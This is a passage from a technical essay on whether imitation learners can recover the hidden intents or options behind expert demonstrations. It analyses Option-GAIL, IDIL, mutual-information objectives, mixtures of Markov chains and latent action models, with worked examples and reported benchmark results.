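ρ_E(s,a,x,x⁻) = ρ_E(s,a) · p(x,x⁻|s,a).

Ordinary demonstrations give an estimate of the first factor. The second is the probability of each pair of intents given a state and action, and we can't carry out the division in the theorem without it. For the left-right expert, the first factor gives only the total weight of L, which is 0.5. The three columns of the table above split that 0.5 among the intent pairs in different ways, and each split corresponds to a different κ.

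A learner might fill in the second factor from its own current model. If that model has κ = 0, it gives L a weight of 0.05 at the first step, 0 after L and 0.45 after R. When the learner compares this "expert" table with its own, the two match perfectly, even if the real expert had κ = 0.8. The theorem still holds, since the table does determine κ = 0, but the table came from the learner's model.

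Looking at whole sequences would expose this mistake, because an expert with κ = 0.8 often goes left twice in a row, which is impossible under the κ = 0 model. But sequences do not always help. An expert with κ = 1/2, whose actions are independent fair coin tosses, might pick a new intent at random at every step and always act on it. Or it might keep its first intent throughout and ignore it, tossing a coin for each action. At γ = 0.9, keeping intent L from one step to the next has weight 0.225 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, so the two extended measures differ, and each determines its own agent model. Both experts produce every sequence of actions with the same probability, though, so a learner without labels would have no reason to prefer one table to the other.

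## Learning intents that nobody recorded

If the demonstrations contain no intents, a learner can guess them from its current model of the expert. Option-GAIL (Jing and colleagues) and IDIL (Seo and Unhelkar) both do this. They use the current π and ζ to label every recorded step with an intent, refit π and ζ as if those labels had been recorded, and repeat. Statisticians call this pattern expectation-maximisation (EM), where the labelling is the E-step and the refitting is the M-step.

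### One round of the loop

The learner starts with a randomly initialised agent model. For each demonstration, it looks for the most probable sequence of intents given the recorded states and actions. The environment's transition probabilities don't depend on the intents, so they are the same for every candidate sequence and drop out of the comparison. That leaves the score

Σ_t [ log ζ(x_t|s_t,x_{t−1}) + log π(a_t|s_t,x_t) ].

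With 4 intents and 100 steps there are 4^100 candidate sequences, but the learner doesn't have to try them all. Let α_t(x) be the best score of any sequence up to step t that ends in intent x. Then

α_t(x) = log π(a_t|s_t,x) + max over x⁻ of [ α_{t−1}(x⁻) + log ζ(x|s_t,x⁻) ].

The learner fills in these scores from the first step to the last, picks the best final intent and traces back the choices that led to it. This is the Viterbi algorithm (1967). The computation grows with the length of the run and the square of the number of intents. When Jing and colleagues timed it with two to six options, it took less than 0.2% of the total learning time.

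Suppose the left-right expert keeps its intent with probability 0.8 at each step, but slips and takes the wrong action at 10% of steps. The recording shows a single R with several Ls on either side. If the expert intended L throughout, it kept its intent, slipped, and kept its intent again, which has probability 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.064. If it switched its intent to R and then back to L, the corresponding probability is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036. The algorithm therefore labels the R as a slip.

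To refit the model, both algorithms run it in the environment and compare its runs with the labelled demonstrations. Option-GAIL trains a discriminator like Ho and Ermon's, but with the current and previous intents as additional inputs. It then improves ζ and π in turn by reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's output as the cost.

IDIL matches the two smaller tables from the previous section separately. It updates π by treating (s,x) as the state and matching ρ(s,a,x), with ζ held fixed. It updates ζ by treating (s,x⁻) as the state and the new intent as the action, and matching ρ(s,x,x⁻), with π held fixed. Each is an ordinary imitation problem, which IDIL solves with IQ-Learn, a 2021 method that learns values for state-action pairs and needs no discriminator. IDIL relabels the demonstrations after every 200 updates.

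### Why a wrong model can have zero loss

Seo and Unhelkar analyse IDIL as if the labelling step produced the target

ρ̂(s,a,x,x⁻) = ρ_E(s,a) · p(x,x⁻|s,a,N),

where N is the current agent model. In the previous section, a learner with κ = 0 matched such a target perfectly, and the same thing can happen in any environment.

Suppose N already has the expert's ρ(s,a) but the wrong intents. Under N, the probability of a pair of intents given s and a is N's extended measure divided by ρ_N(s,a). Substituting this into the target gives

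ρ̂(s,a,x,x⁻) = ρ_E(s,a) · ρ_N(s,a,x,x⁻) / ρ_N(s,a) = ρ_N(s,a,x,x⁻),

because ρ_N(s,a) and ρ_E(s,a) are equal. The target is the learner's own table, so the loss is zero and the refit has nothing to correct. Any agent model with the right ρ(s,a) passes this test, however wrong its intents are.

Neither paper draws this conclusion, but both convergence proofs contain the more general equality behind it. An f-divergence depends on the ratio of two distributions, and the factor p(x,x⁻|s,a,N) appears in both the learner's table and the target. It cancels, which leaves

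D(ρ_N(s,a,x,x⁻) ‖ ρ̂(s,a,x,x⁻)) = D(ρ_N(s,a) ‖ ρ_E(s,a)).

So immediately after labelling, the loss on the extended measure equals the loss on ρ(s,a) that both papers reject as ambiguous. Jing and colleagues mention this equality as an advantage, because lowering one loss lowers the other. They also state that zero loss would mean the learner has the expert's policy. That would follow if the target were the expert's true extended measure, but their proof also takes the intents from the learner's model.

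Until ρ(s,a) matches, refitting can still change the intents, because the target stays fixed between labelling steps. The learner's final intents may then depend on its random starting point.

### What whole runs add

In practice, neither algorithm labels each state-action pair on its own. The Viterbi algorithm uses the whole run, including which action followed which.

Take the left-right expert without slips, with κ = 0.8. Suppose the learner already knows that each intent leads to its own side, but assumes κ = 1/2. At γ = 0.9, the two ways of labelling give these weights:

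| | Learner's own table | Target built pair by pair | Labels from whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent L at the first step | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Intent L after L | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.36 |
| Intent L after R | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.09 |
| Total for L | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The pair-by-pair target matches the learner's table in every row, so the learner would never move from κ = 1/2. The whole-run labels show that L follows L much more often than the learner assumed. One round of refitting ζ to these labels gives the correct value, 0.36/0.45 = 0.8.

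We can write the whole-run target as

(1−γ) Σ_t γ^t E[ 1(s_t=s, a_t=a) · p(x_t=x, x_{t−1}=x⁻ | the whole run, N) ],

where the average is over the expert's runs. Summing over the intents still gives ρ_E(s,a). But the other entries now depend on the order of the expert's actions as well as on N, so a learner with the right ρ(s,a) can have a positive loss. What the loop can recover is then limited by what the recorded sequences determine, which is often much more than ρ(s,a) does.

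The learner can still get stuck. If its initial policy chooses between two actions with equal probability under both intents, the actions give no evidence about the intent. If the learner weights every possible intent sequence by its probability, the refit then returns the same policy, however persistent the expert is. Random initial values usually break the tie between the intents, but they don't guarantee that the learner moves towards the right answer.

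Picking only the most probable sequence also introduces a bias. In the example with slips, even a learner with the correct model would label every isolated R among Ls as a slip. When the intents on either side are L, this label is right 64% of the time, and the other 36% of the time it misses two real changes of intent. Refitting to these labels therefore tends to make intents look more persistent than they are. The convergence theorem of Jing and colleagues requires the learner to sample intents in proportion to their probability. They use the most probable sequence instead because it takes less computation, and they report that training still converged in their experiments. This is little evidence against the bias, since training can converge to the wrong persistence.

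### What the convergence theorems guarantee

IDIL's theorem gives two conditions under which the loss does not rise from one round to the next. One is that each update to the parameters is small enough for a first-order approximation. The other is that three estimates of the expert's extended measure roughly agree:

- the target ρ̂ above;
- the labelled ρ(s,x,x⁻) multiplied by the current policy π;
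- the table that results from moving the labelled data one step forward under the current π, ζ and P.

Seo and Unhelkar note that this guarantees only a local optimum of an approximate objective. They add that a stronger result is possible when every demonstration has intent labels, and that their experiments are more encouraging than the theorem.

The conditions can also hold when the learner's answer is wrong. For the expert with κ = 0.8 and the learner with κ = 1/2, the three estimates agree except at the first step, and the loss stays at zero. The theorem is true in this case but doesn't help the learner find the expert's κ.

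The theorem for Option-GAIL shows that the loss can only fall, assuming that the learner samples intents correctly and every refit lowers the loss. In 2025, Seo and Unhelkar extended IDIL's theorem to teams whose members see only part of the situation. They state that, without labels or rules for the subtasks, several solutions can fit the same demonstrations, and they recommend labelling some runs to narrow the choice.

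### Rewarding intents that are easy to guess

Another family of methods tries to make the intents meaningful by adding a term to the objective. Hausman and colleagues give the learner a randomly drawn intention as an extra input and reward it for behaving in a way that reveals the intention. The underlying quantity is the mutual information between the intention and a state-action pair,

I = H(x) − H(x|s,a),

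where H(x) is the uncertainty about the intention beforehand and H(x|s,a) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing one pair. If the learner ignores its intention, I is 0. If every pair reveals the intention, I equals H(x), which is 1 bit for two equally common intentions.

The learner usually can't compute H(x|s,a) exactly, so it trains a second network, q(x|s,a), to guess the intention from the pair. Then

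I ≥ H(x) + E[log q(x|s,a)],

and the gap is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the network's guesses. The reward for the policy is log q(x|s,a), which is highest when the network guesses correctly with confidence. The extra term in *InfoGAIL* is similar.

In simulation, this term kept the learner from ignoring its intention. Hausman and colleagues mixed demonstrations of a two-legged robot running forwards, running backwards and jumping. With the term, the three intentions corresponded to the three skills, and the learner performed each about as well as its expert. Without it, all three intentions led to jumping. On a humanoid, the learner with the term did well at running forwards and balancing but less well at running backwards, while the learner without it only balanced. When the intention was continuous and a robot arm had four targets, the full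 method found only two of them.

The skills in these tests are easier to separate than the experts in the two rooms. A robot running forwards can't run backwards at the next step, so the dynamics rule out many ways of combining the recorded pairs. In the two rooms, a learner can combine any action in room 1 with any action in room 2.

Suppose a learner there has two equally common intentions. With the first it goes left with probability p in room 1 and q in room 2, and with the second it goes left with probabilities 1−p and 1−q. Every choice of p and q gives the correct ρ(s,a). The mutual information in bits is

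I = 1 − ½[h(p) + h(q)],

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the uncertainty of a coin with probability p.

| Learner's two intentions | p and q | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Population A: always left, or always right | 1 and 1 | 1 bit |
| Population B: left then right by room, or the reverse | 1 and 0 | 1 bit |
| Mostly left in both rooms, or mostly right | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.28 bits |
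| Coin toss with either intention | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

A and B tie again. The term rules out the coin toss and the third row, even if the real experts have mild preferences like those in the third row. A learner that maximises the term while matching ρ(s,a) will therefore choose A or B, the two most sharply divided populations, regardless of which population produced the data.

Guessing the intention from a whole run instead of a single pair would not solve this, because over a long run the first three rows would all reveal the intention almost perfectly and get nearly the same score. In any case, the learner calculates the term from its own runs, so the term contains no evidence about the expert. To tell A from B, the part of the objective that compares the learner with the expert would have to use more than one step at a time.

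In one experiment by Hausman and colleagues, the method found an intention that the expert did not have. They took demonstrations of an arm that always reached a single target in the same way, used only a subset of the recorded pairs to give the learner more freedom, and trained with two intentions. The learner found two different routes to the target. They correctly present this as a way to discover alternative solutions, but the second route came from the term rather than the expert.

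Directed-information methods let the intention change during a run. They reward the learner when its states and actions so far reveal its current intention, beyond what its earlier intentions already reveal:

Σ_t I(x_t ; s_0, a_0, …, s_t, a_t | x_0, …, x_{t−1}).

For a left-right learner whose actions always reveal its intents, this sum is the uncertainty of the intent sequence. Over ten steps it is 10 bits at κ = 1/2, about 7.5 bits at κ = 0.8, and 1 bit at κ = 0 or κ = 1. A learner that could adjust κ to maximise the sum would therefore set κ = 1/2, choosing each intent by a fresh coin toss, however persistent the expert's intents are.

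According to Jing and colleagues, the published versions don't train both levels together. They first use behavioural cloning to learn how intents change, then keep that part, ζ, fixed while they train the policy for each intent. The directed-information term then can't distort how long intents persist, but it can't correct mistakes in that either. When Jing and colleagues fixed ζ this way in their own system, the reward on a simulated hopping robot fell from 3,700 to 437. This is evidence against fixing ζ early, but weaker evidence about the directed-information term itself.

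*Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* instead uses inferred intentions to predict which states an agent will visit later. In the two-room example, intentions completely determine the actions but cannot improve these predictions, because the next room is random.

### Does labelling intents improve the return?

Jing and colleagues tested Option-GAIL on four simulated robot tasks with four options each. The most informative comparison is with a version of Option-GAIL that keeps the two-level policy but matches only ρ(s,a).

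| Task | Expert | Two-level policy, ρ(s,a) only | Option-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping | 3,656 | 3,697 | 3,700 |
| Walking | 5,006 | 3,688 | 4,837 |
| Pushing an obstacle out of the way | 116.6 | 20.5 | 95.0 |
| Closing a microwave door | 149.7 | 57.0 | 100.7 |

Adding the intents to the comparison clearly helped on three of the four tasks. Jing and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of ρ(s,a), but ambiguity alone can't lower the return if the reward depends only on the current state and action. The simpler learner must have failed to match ρ(s,a). More likely, the intents helped by giving the discriminator a more useful signal during training.

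The experts for hopping and walking came from an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm without options, so there were no true options to recover. As evidence that Option-GAIL learns to switch correctly, the paper shows that the learner's options follow the same pattern as those inferred from the expert's runs. But the learner's model inferred both sets, so their agreement shows that the model is consistent, not that the expert switched at those moments. The version that matched only ρ(s,a) was often inconsistent. When given three to six options on the hopping task, the learner always used three.

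Seo and Unhelkar tested IDIL on tasks where the expert does have intents. In the first, an agent must visit two to five landmarks in an empty square, in any order. It gets a reward of 10 for each new landmark and loses 0.1 per step. A hand-written expert repeatedly picks an unvisited landmark and goes there, and the learner trains on 50 of its runs. In OneMover, a similar hand-written expert carries boxes to a truck on a 7-by-7 grid. In Movers, the learner trains on 44 recordings of people who moved boxes together with a robot. Some versions of IDIL also received the true intents for 20% of the runs.

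| Task | Expert | IQ-Learn, no intents | IDIL, no labels | IDIL, 20% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 landmarks | 15.2 | −2.6 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 3 landmarks | 22.3 | 6.1 | 20.6 | 22.3 |
| 4 landmarks | 29.1 | −8.7 | 13.6 | 24.6 |
| 5 landmarks | 40.1 | −10.9 | 27.9 | 32.8 |
| OneMover | −46.8 | −45.7 | −45.5 | −46.0 |
| Movers | −67.6 | −65.6 | −68.3 | −68.2 |

These scores are averages of three trials, using the best point on each trial's learning curve out of as many as 300 evaluations of eight episodes each. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the results of every method that trains in the environment, and may be why IDIL beats the expert with two landmarks. It also requires the true reward, which an imitation learner wouldn't normally have. Most of the differences on the landmark tasks are too large for this selection to explain, although IQ-Learn's score with three landmarks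 varied by about 15 points between trials.

IQ-Learn matched the expert on both box-moving tasks but failed with landmarks. Seo and Unhelkar attribute this to experts with different intents choosing opposite actions at the same place, which IQ-Learn can't tell apart. This is plausible, but conflicting actions alone don't prevent a policy from matching the expert's ρ(s,a), because some Markovian policy always does. There are two more specific explanations that the experiments don't test.

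The policy network may be unable to represent conflicting expert actions. Halfway between two landmarks, the expert sometimes moves left and sometimes right. A network that outputs a single bell curve over velocities has to either average these into a velocity near zero or cover both with a very wide curve. A network that outputs a distribution with two peaks could represent both choices without any information about intents.

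The other possible cause is that the recorded state contains only the agent's position, but the reward depends on which landmarks it has already visited. The reward is then not a function of the recorded state and action, so even a perfect match of ρ(s,a) wouldn't guarantee the expert's return. An agent could match the expert's average share of time at each landmark and still visit the same one twice in a single run.

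IDIL has this second problem too, because its next intent depends only on the position and the previous intent. If there are four landmarks and the expert picks at random among the unvisited ones, the closest agent model picks each new target at random from the other three. It reaches only 3.1 different landmarks on average in its first four trips, and would lose almost 9 points if the episode ended there.

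But the missing information can't fully explain IDIL's low score with four landmarks. The labelled version has the same incomplete state and scored 11 points more, so IDIL without labels must also have failed to find the best model available to it. Repeating the experiment with the visited landmarks added to the state, and with a two-peaked policy for IQ-Learn, would show how much each explanation contributes.

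The training method also makes a large difference. IDIL-J, a variant that uses the same inferred intents but matches the full extended measure in one step instead of matching two smaller tables, scored −4.2 with four landmarks and −152 in Movers. The two objectives are mathematically equivalent, so the gap must come from training. Option-GAIL scored −13.3 and −200 on the same tasks. Seo and Unhelkar had to adapt its code for discrete states, and suspect that the resulting large inputs made its discriminator hard to train.

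On six standard robot simulations where the experts had no particular intents, IDIL and IQ-Learn both came close to the expert or matched it. IDIL used four intents, a number set in advance. On the humanoid, it scored 5,370 against the expert's 5,313, so a learner can earn the full return using intents that the expert didn't have.

### Does the learner find the right intents?

Seo and Unhelkar tested whether IDIL had learned the expert's intents by having it infer the intent at every step of runs it had not trained on. Every version they tested was trained with intent labels for 20% of the training runs.

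| Task | Random guess | Option-GAIL | IDIL-J | IDIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 landmarks | 33% | 44% | 64% | 93% |
| 5 landmarks | 20% | 20% | 53% | 83% |
| OneMover | 25% | 38% | 32% | 62% |
| Movers | 20% | 38% | 48% | 60% |

IDIL did much better than the other methods on every task. In OneMover and Movers, it matched the expert's return but inferred the wrong intent at about 40% of steps. With five landmarks, it inferred the intent correctly more often, but its return was 7 points below the expert's.

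Even a perfect model could have an accuracy of only 60%, because when someone's first few steps lead towards two boxes, it can't always tell which one they mean to pick up. The accuracy of the true model would show how much of the error is unavoidable. Seo and Unhelkar could have calculated it for OneMover, where they wrote the expert themselves, but they don't report it.

They also don't report accuracy without labels, because nothing would then connect the learner's intent 1 with a particular landmark. One could solve this by trying every renaming of the learned intents and reporting the best match. Without such a test, the figures show how well IDIL extends a few labels to other runs, but not whether the loop can find the expert's intents without labels.

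The 2025 team study by Seo and Unhelkar has the same gap. Its algorithm, DTIL, runs the IDIL loop separately for each team member, using what that member could see. In two-person tasks with hand-written experts, the version with 20% of the labels inferred subtasks correctly 57% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% to 50% for random guesses.

Labels helped most in the smaller of two conveyor-belt tasks, where DTIL scored 16.8 without them and 21.6 with them, compared with 24.1 for the experts. IQ-Learn, applied to each team member separately and without any subtasks, scored 14.7 in that task but did about as well as DTIL in the other two-person tasks. In battles from a strategy game, where the experts had no subtasks, both methods won 47% of the time. DTIL earned slightly more reward than IQ-Learn in these battles, but still much less than the experts.

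The team study also included BTIL, an older method that stores its model as tables and learns only from the recordings. In the two-person version of Movers, BTIL inferred the subtasks correctly about 90% of the time, the best result of the tested methods, against 78% for DTIL. But when it performed the task itself, it scored −150 in every trial, one of the worst results, while the experts and DTIL with labels both averaged −99. Seo and Unhelkar attribute the low score to the same build-up of errors that affects behavioural cloning.

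## What whole trajectories and labels can identify

If the left-right expert never slips, the learner can estimate κ from the ordered actions alone, as the share of steps that repeat the previous action. If 800 of 1,000 consecutive pairs match, the estimate is 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.013.

Order also separates the two populations in the two-room building. About half of all two-step recordings cover both rooms, and any one of them shows whether the person goes the same way in both (population A) or opposite ways (population B).

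More generally, let h be a history up to and including the current state. If h occurs with positive probability, then

P(a|h) = P(h,a) / P(h).

The trajectory distribution therefore determines what any expert does, with or without memory, after every history that can occur. This is all there is to identify about the policy in the black-box sense of Laroche and colleagues. The distribution does not determine which intents produced the behaviour, or what the expert would do after histories that never occur.

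### A fair coin fits two kinds of expert

Even complete sequences do not always identify the intent, as the earlier expert with κ = 1/2 illustrates. Each sequence of T actions has probability 2^−T whether the expert has one intent and tosses a fair coin at every step, or has two intents, "go left" and "go right", and redraws between them at random at every step.

The same trick works on any agent model (π, ζ). Define a new intent as the pair (x,a), meaning the old intent together with the action it leads to, and let

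ζ'((x,a) | s,(x⁻,a⁻)) = ζ(x|s,x⁻) π(a|s,x).

The new policy always takes the action a that is part of the intent, so all the expert's randomness is now in its intents. Every trajectory keeps its probability, because the product of ζ and π at each step is unchanged. A model with 4 intents and 5 actions becomes one with up to 20 intents.

So behaviour alone can't prove that an expert picks its actions at random rather than constantly changing its intent. A learner can rule out constant changes of intent only by limiting the number of intents or by preferring smaller models. For the left-right expert who slips at 10% of steps, the larger model includes an intent to go right once and then continue as if the intent had been to go left.

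Slips cause trouble even when the goal isn't to recover intents as such. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives a one-step example in which noise corrupts the expert's choices and the learner has to recover the noise-free policy. Suppose an expert goes left 90% of the time. It might always intend to go left, but have a fault that replaces its choice with a coin toss 20% of the time. Or it might intend to go left 90% of the time and have no faults. If going right is heavily penalized, the two intended policies have very different returns, and the learner can't tell which is correct without knowing the fault rate.

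### Which ambiguities matter

Three kinds of ambiguity can survive a perfect match of the trajectory distribution:

| Ambiguity | Example | Effect on copying behaviour | Effect on reading intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed intents | "Go left" is intent 1 or intent 2 | None | The learner has groups without names |
| One intent split into copies | L₁ and L₂ both mean "go left" | None, but learning takes more data | The learner reports distinctions that the expert doesn't make |
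| Different models with the same trajectories | One random intent, or two that change at every step | None in the same environment | The learner's account of the expert can be wrong throughout |

Copies also occur when intents last for a whole run. Gupta, Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2016) point out in *On Mixtures of Markov Chains* that if two groups behave identically, the data look the same however we divide the runs between them, and longer runs don't help. A learner can remove copies by merging intents that lead to the same behaviour from then on.

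The column on copying assumes that the learner draws intents from the distribution it learned. If someone sets the intent by hand, two perfect copies of the coin-tossing expert can behave differently. The copy with two intents always goes left when its intent is set to left, while the copy with one intent has no such setting.

### Intents that last for a whole run

Gupta and colleagues give the motivating example of a maps app, which people open to find a nearby business, get directions or see where they are, without telling the app which. They model each intent as a Markov chain over the user's actions, so a collection of sessions is a mixture of chains. They prove that sequences of three states are enough to recover the chains.

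Two steps may be too few. Suppose half of a population goes left 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so the chance of L is 0.5 and the chance of LL is 0.41. Both chances are the same in a population where 60% of people go left about 17% of the time and 40% go left about 99% of the time. The chance of LLL is 0.365 in the first population and 0.391 in the second. There are three unknowns (two probabilities and a share), so we need a third equation.

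The theorem covers L chains on the same n states and has three conditions:

- There are at least twice as many states as chains, so n ≥ 2L.
- Every chain has a positive probability of starting in every state.
- The chains are "well-distributed", an algebraic condition that excludes certain coincidences among their transition probabilities. Randomly chosen chains satisfy it with probability 1.

The exact probabilities of all three-state sequences then determine every transition matrix and every starting probability, up to the order of the chains. To prove this, we fix a middle state j and put the probability of i → j → k in row i and column k of a table. Once we know the chain and the middle state, the previous state doesn't help predict the next one. The table is therefore a sum of L tables, one per chain, each a column times a row.

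One such table can usually be split in many ways. But the move from i to j is the first step in the table for j and the second step in the table for i, so the two splits must agree on that move. Applying this condition to every pair of states, together with an eigenvector calculation, determines the splits uniquely, except for the order of their parts.

We can apply this to experts by treating each state-action pair as one state of the chain. Experts in the same environment then follow different chains because their policies lead to different next actions. The two-room building fails the third condition for any two policies, because the next room there doesn't depend on anything that came before. Populations A and B are still easy to tell apart, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

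Even for three steps, the learner has to estimate the probability of every sequence. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, there are 4,000 state-action pairs and 64 billion possible three-step sequences.

The method in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (Kausik, Tan and Tewari, 2022) needs longer runs but far less data of this kind. It sorts the runs into groups, then estimates a model for each group. In the version for decision processes, the groups differ in how the environment responds, which reflects hidden context rather than intent. For experts who share an environment, we again need the version for Markov chains, applied to state-action pairs.

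The theorem assumes that each chain settles into its long-run behaviour within a mixing time t_mix. It also assumes that any two groups have some state that both visit with long-run frequency at least α, and from which their next-state distributions differ by at least Δ. With K groups and S states, roughly K²S runs of length K^{3/2}·t_mix are enough to sort every run correctly with high probability. These figures omit logarithms and factors that depend on α, Δ and the size of the smallest group, and those factors can be large. For example, the required number of runs grows as 1/α³, which is 8,000 when α is 0.05.

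A single run of this length is too short to estimate the next-state distributions well, but all the runs together are enough to find the K-dimensional space that contains the groups' distributions. Projecting each run's estimates onto that space removes most of their noise, so runs from the same group end up close together.

The second assumption fails in population A because people who always go left and people who always go right have no state-action pair in common. Kausik and colleagues suggest also comparing how often each run visits each pair, which would separate these two groups.

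They tested the method on 1,000 runs in an 8-by-8 grid, with two hidden environments and the same policy in both. It sorted an average of 96.6% of the runs correctly, compared with 73.2% for expectation-maximisation (EM) from random starting points. Both had the same data, so much of the EM learner's error came from getting stuck at poor solutions, a risk that IDIL's loop shares. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) gives an error bound for mixtures of Markov chains that shrinks as 1/(mT) for m runs of T steps, while an earlier bound shrinks only as 1/(mT^{2/3}). The new bound doesn't apply when the learner must also estimate the size of each group, and it relies on a maximum-likelihood estimate that may be hard to compute.

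### Groups with different goals

In *TRAIL-IRL*, Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) also look for the rewards behind each group. In their model, every run comes from one of K rewards combined with one of H temperatures. The temperature sets how randomly the expert acts, so a direct walker and a meandering one can be heading for the same destination.

The distribution of long enough runs determines K, H, the rewards, the temperatures and the share of each reward-temperature combination, up to renaming, if several conditions hold. The learner must know the environment and the discount factor. Every state must be reachable from every other, and every combination of reward and temperature must occur. Each expert must maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, and the rewards must be weighted sums of known features. Under these conditions, 2KH|S| − 1 steps are always enough, which comes to 639 for two rewards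 and two temperatures on the 80-cell grid used in the simulations. Shorter runs may also be enough.

The proof relies on the same division that recovers a Markovian policy from ρ. In one endless run, the share of time spent on each state-action pair determines that run's policy. Pooling loses this information only because it averages over runs with different policies.

Many rewards fit the same policy, so Zhu and colleagues allow only one of them. They require the rewards for the actions in each state to average zero, which removes potential shaping, and they fix the overall size of the reward. The two gym-goers from earlier share a policy but have different goals. If all four steps count equally, both of their rewards become +1 for any step that ends at the gym and −1 for any step that ends at home. The theorem recovers this shared reward, so we still can't tell which of the two people we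 are watching.

Allowing for different temperatures still matters, because a learner that assumes everyone acts equally randomly may mistake carelessness for a difference in goals. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for long enough runs, a mixture of KH rewards with one shared temperature can't produce the same trajectories as K rewards with two or more temperatures.

The theorem can determine K and H from an exact distribution, but with finite data the learner has to choose them by some criterion. In simulations with 300 runs of 1,000 steps, a standard criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters found the correct numbers in 90% to 100% of trials, but the simulated data came from the model that the method assumes. Kausik and colleagues cite a warning that likelihood-based choices of the number of groups can be wrong even with infinite data. On 140 yearly migrations by 79 white storks,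 the method of Zhu and colleagues chose four rewards and three temperatures, but there are no known correct numbers to compare these with.

### Intents that change during a run

When the intent can change at every step, the model resembles a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state follows a Markov chain and each observation depends only on the current unseen state. The left-right expert is a hidden Markov model with the intent as the unseen state and the action as the observation.

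Let the expert keep its intent with probability κ and take the wrong action with probability ε. If we write L as +1 and R as −1, the correlation between actions k steps apart is

c_k = (1−2ε)² (2κ−1)^k.

Slips weaken every correlation by the same factor, while changes of intent weaken correlations more between actions that are further apart. Hence 2κ−1 = c₂/c₁ and (1−2ε)² = c₁²/c₂, so three consecutive actions are enough to find κ and ε. For example, κ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1 give c₁ = 0.384 and c₂ = 0.230. From these correlations, the first formula gives 2κ−1 = 0.6, so κ = 0.8, and the second gives 1−2ε = ±0.8. The positive root gives ε = 0.1, and the negative root gives ε = 0.9, which is the same expert with the names of the two intents swapped.

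The action repeats the previous one in 69% of steps. Someone who looked only at this rate might conclude that the expert never slips and has κ = 0.69. At κ = 1/2 both correlations are zero and the formulas become 0/0, which is the coin-toss ambiguity again.

With more intents, the argument resembles the one for three-state sequences. Given the current intent, the previous, current and next actions are independent. Three consecutive actions then determine the model up to renaming the intents if the learner knows the number of intents, every intent has positive probability at the start, and two linear independence conditions hold. The first is that no intent's distribution over actions is a linear combination of the others'. The second is that the same holds for the intents' distributions over the next intent. An expert whose actions are fair coin flips violates the second condition if it redraws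 its intent at every step, and the first if its actions don't depend on its intent.

This theorem is hard to apply when the intent is fixed. Gupta and colleagues note that a mixture of L chains on n states becomes a hidden Markov model with nL hidden states, but the standard methods need more observed states than hidden ones.

Zhang and Paschalidis (2020), in *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM*, study the full problem, with environment states, options and rules for ending them. Their algorithm learns from one long sequence of states and actions. It weights every possible option at each step by its probability given the whole sequence, then refits the model. The weighting avoids the bias towards persistent intents that comes from keeping only the most probable sequence of options.

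They prove that, with high probability, the estimates end up within some distance of the expert's true parameters. The proof first considers infinite data, where each round of the algorithm brings the estimate closer to the truth. It then treats finite data as a small disturbance to each round. Among the conditions are these:

- The expert really follows a model of the assumed form, and the learner knows that form, including the number of options.
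- Every choice of option, action and termination has positive probability, and these probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters.
- The recording starts when the process is already in its steady state.
- An option that should continue has a known probability of "failure", in which case a uniformly random option replaces it. This makes the process gradually forget its past, which the proof needs.

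The theorem also requires further regularity conditions. An expert who chooses actions by coin toss under every option satisfies the positivity condition, yet its recordings look the same however long its options last. No algorithm could find the true duration from those recordings, so the remaining conditions must exclude this expert. Two parameter settings that differ only in the names of the options also fit equally well, so the learner can approach the expert's own naming only if it starts close enough to it.

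### How assumptions exclude useless codes

Latent action methods face a similar problem. They learn from video without recorded actions. One network produces a code from two consecutive frames, and another predicts the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. Ideally, the code represents the action. It isn't an intent, because an action directly affects the next frame.

Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, describes how such a code can be useless even when the predictions are perfect:

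- It can be a copy of the next frame.
- If the expert always does the same thing in a given frame, the second network can ignore the code, which may then be the same for every action.
- It can change its meaning, so that code 1 stands for "left" in one frame and "right" in another.

To exclude these cases, Lachapelle allows only a finite number of codes, requires both networks to be continuous and penalises randomness in the code. The next frame must be a deterministic, continuous function of the frame and the action, and different actions in the same frame must have different results. The frames where the expert takes a given action must form one connected region, and the regions for any two actions must meet. With unlimited data, the best solution then gives each action its own code, which has the same meaning in every frame.

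Each action keeps the same code throughout its connected region. If the code for "left" were 1 in some frames and 2 in others, a continuous network would have to output a mixture of the two somewhere in the region, which the penalty rules out. The codes for "left" and "right" must differ where their regions meet, because a shared code would have to predict two different next frames. Since each action keeps one code, the two codes then differ everywhere. We can translate the codes using a small set of labelled actions, because the translation is the same in every frame.

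The assumption that different actions have different results may often fail. Ki, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data*, searched a simulated cube-moving task for different ways to reach the same result. For 95% of the sampled results, they found at least two substantially different action sequences that led there, within a small tolerance. In such cases, the code identifies the result but not the actions that produced it. This kind of overlap is normal for intents. Drivers and train passengers both begin their commute by walking to the front door, and a learner can't tell them apart until their paths diverge.

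### What a few labels add

Once a learner has found the right groups, it needs very few labels to name them. Suppose each expert keeps one intent for a whole run and takes the matching action 90% of the time. The learner has found one group that mostly goes left and one that mostly goes right. One expert then tells us that its intent was "left", and its run is LLRLL. This run has probability 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.066 in the first group and 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00009 in the second, so the odds are 729 to 1 that "left" is the first group's name. One labelled run per intent is enough to name every group, and the last group can be named by elimination without a label. The number of labels needed depends on the number of intents, however large the environment is.

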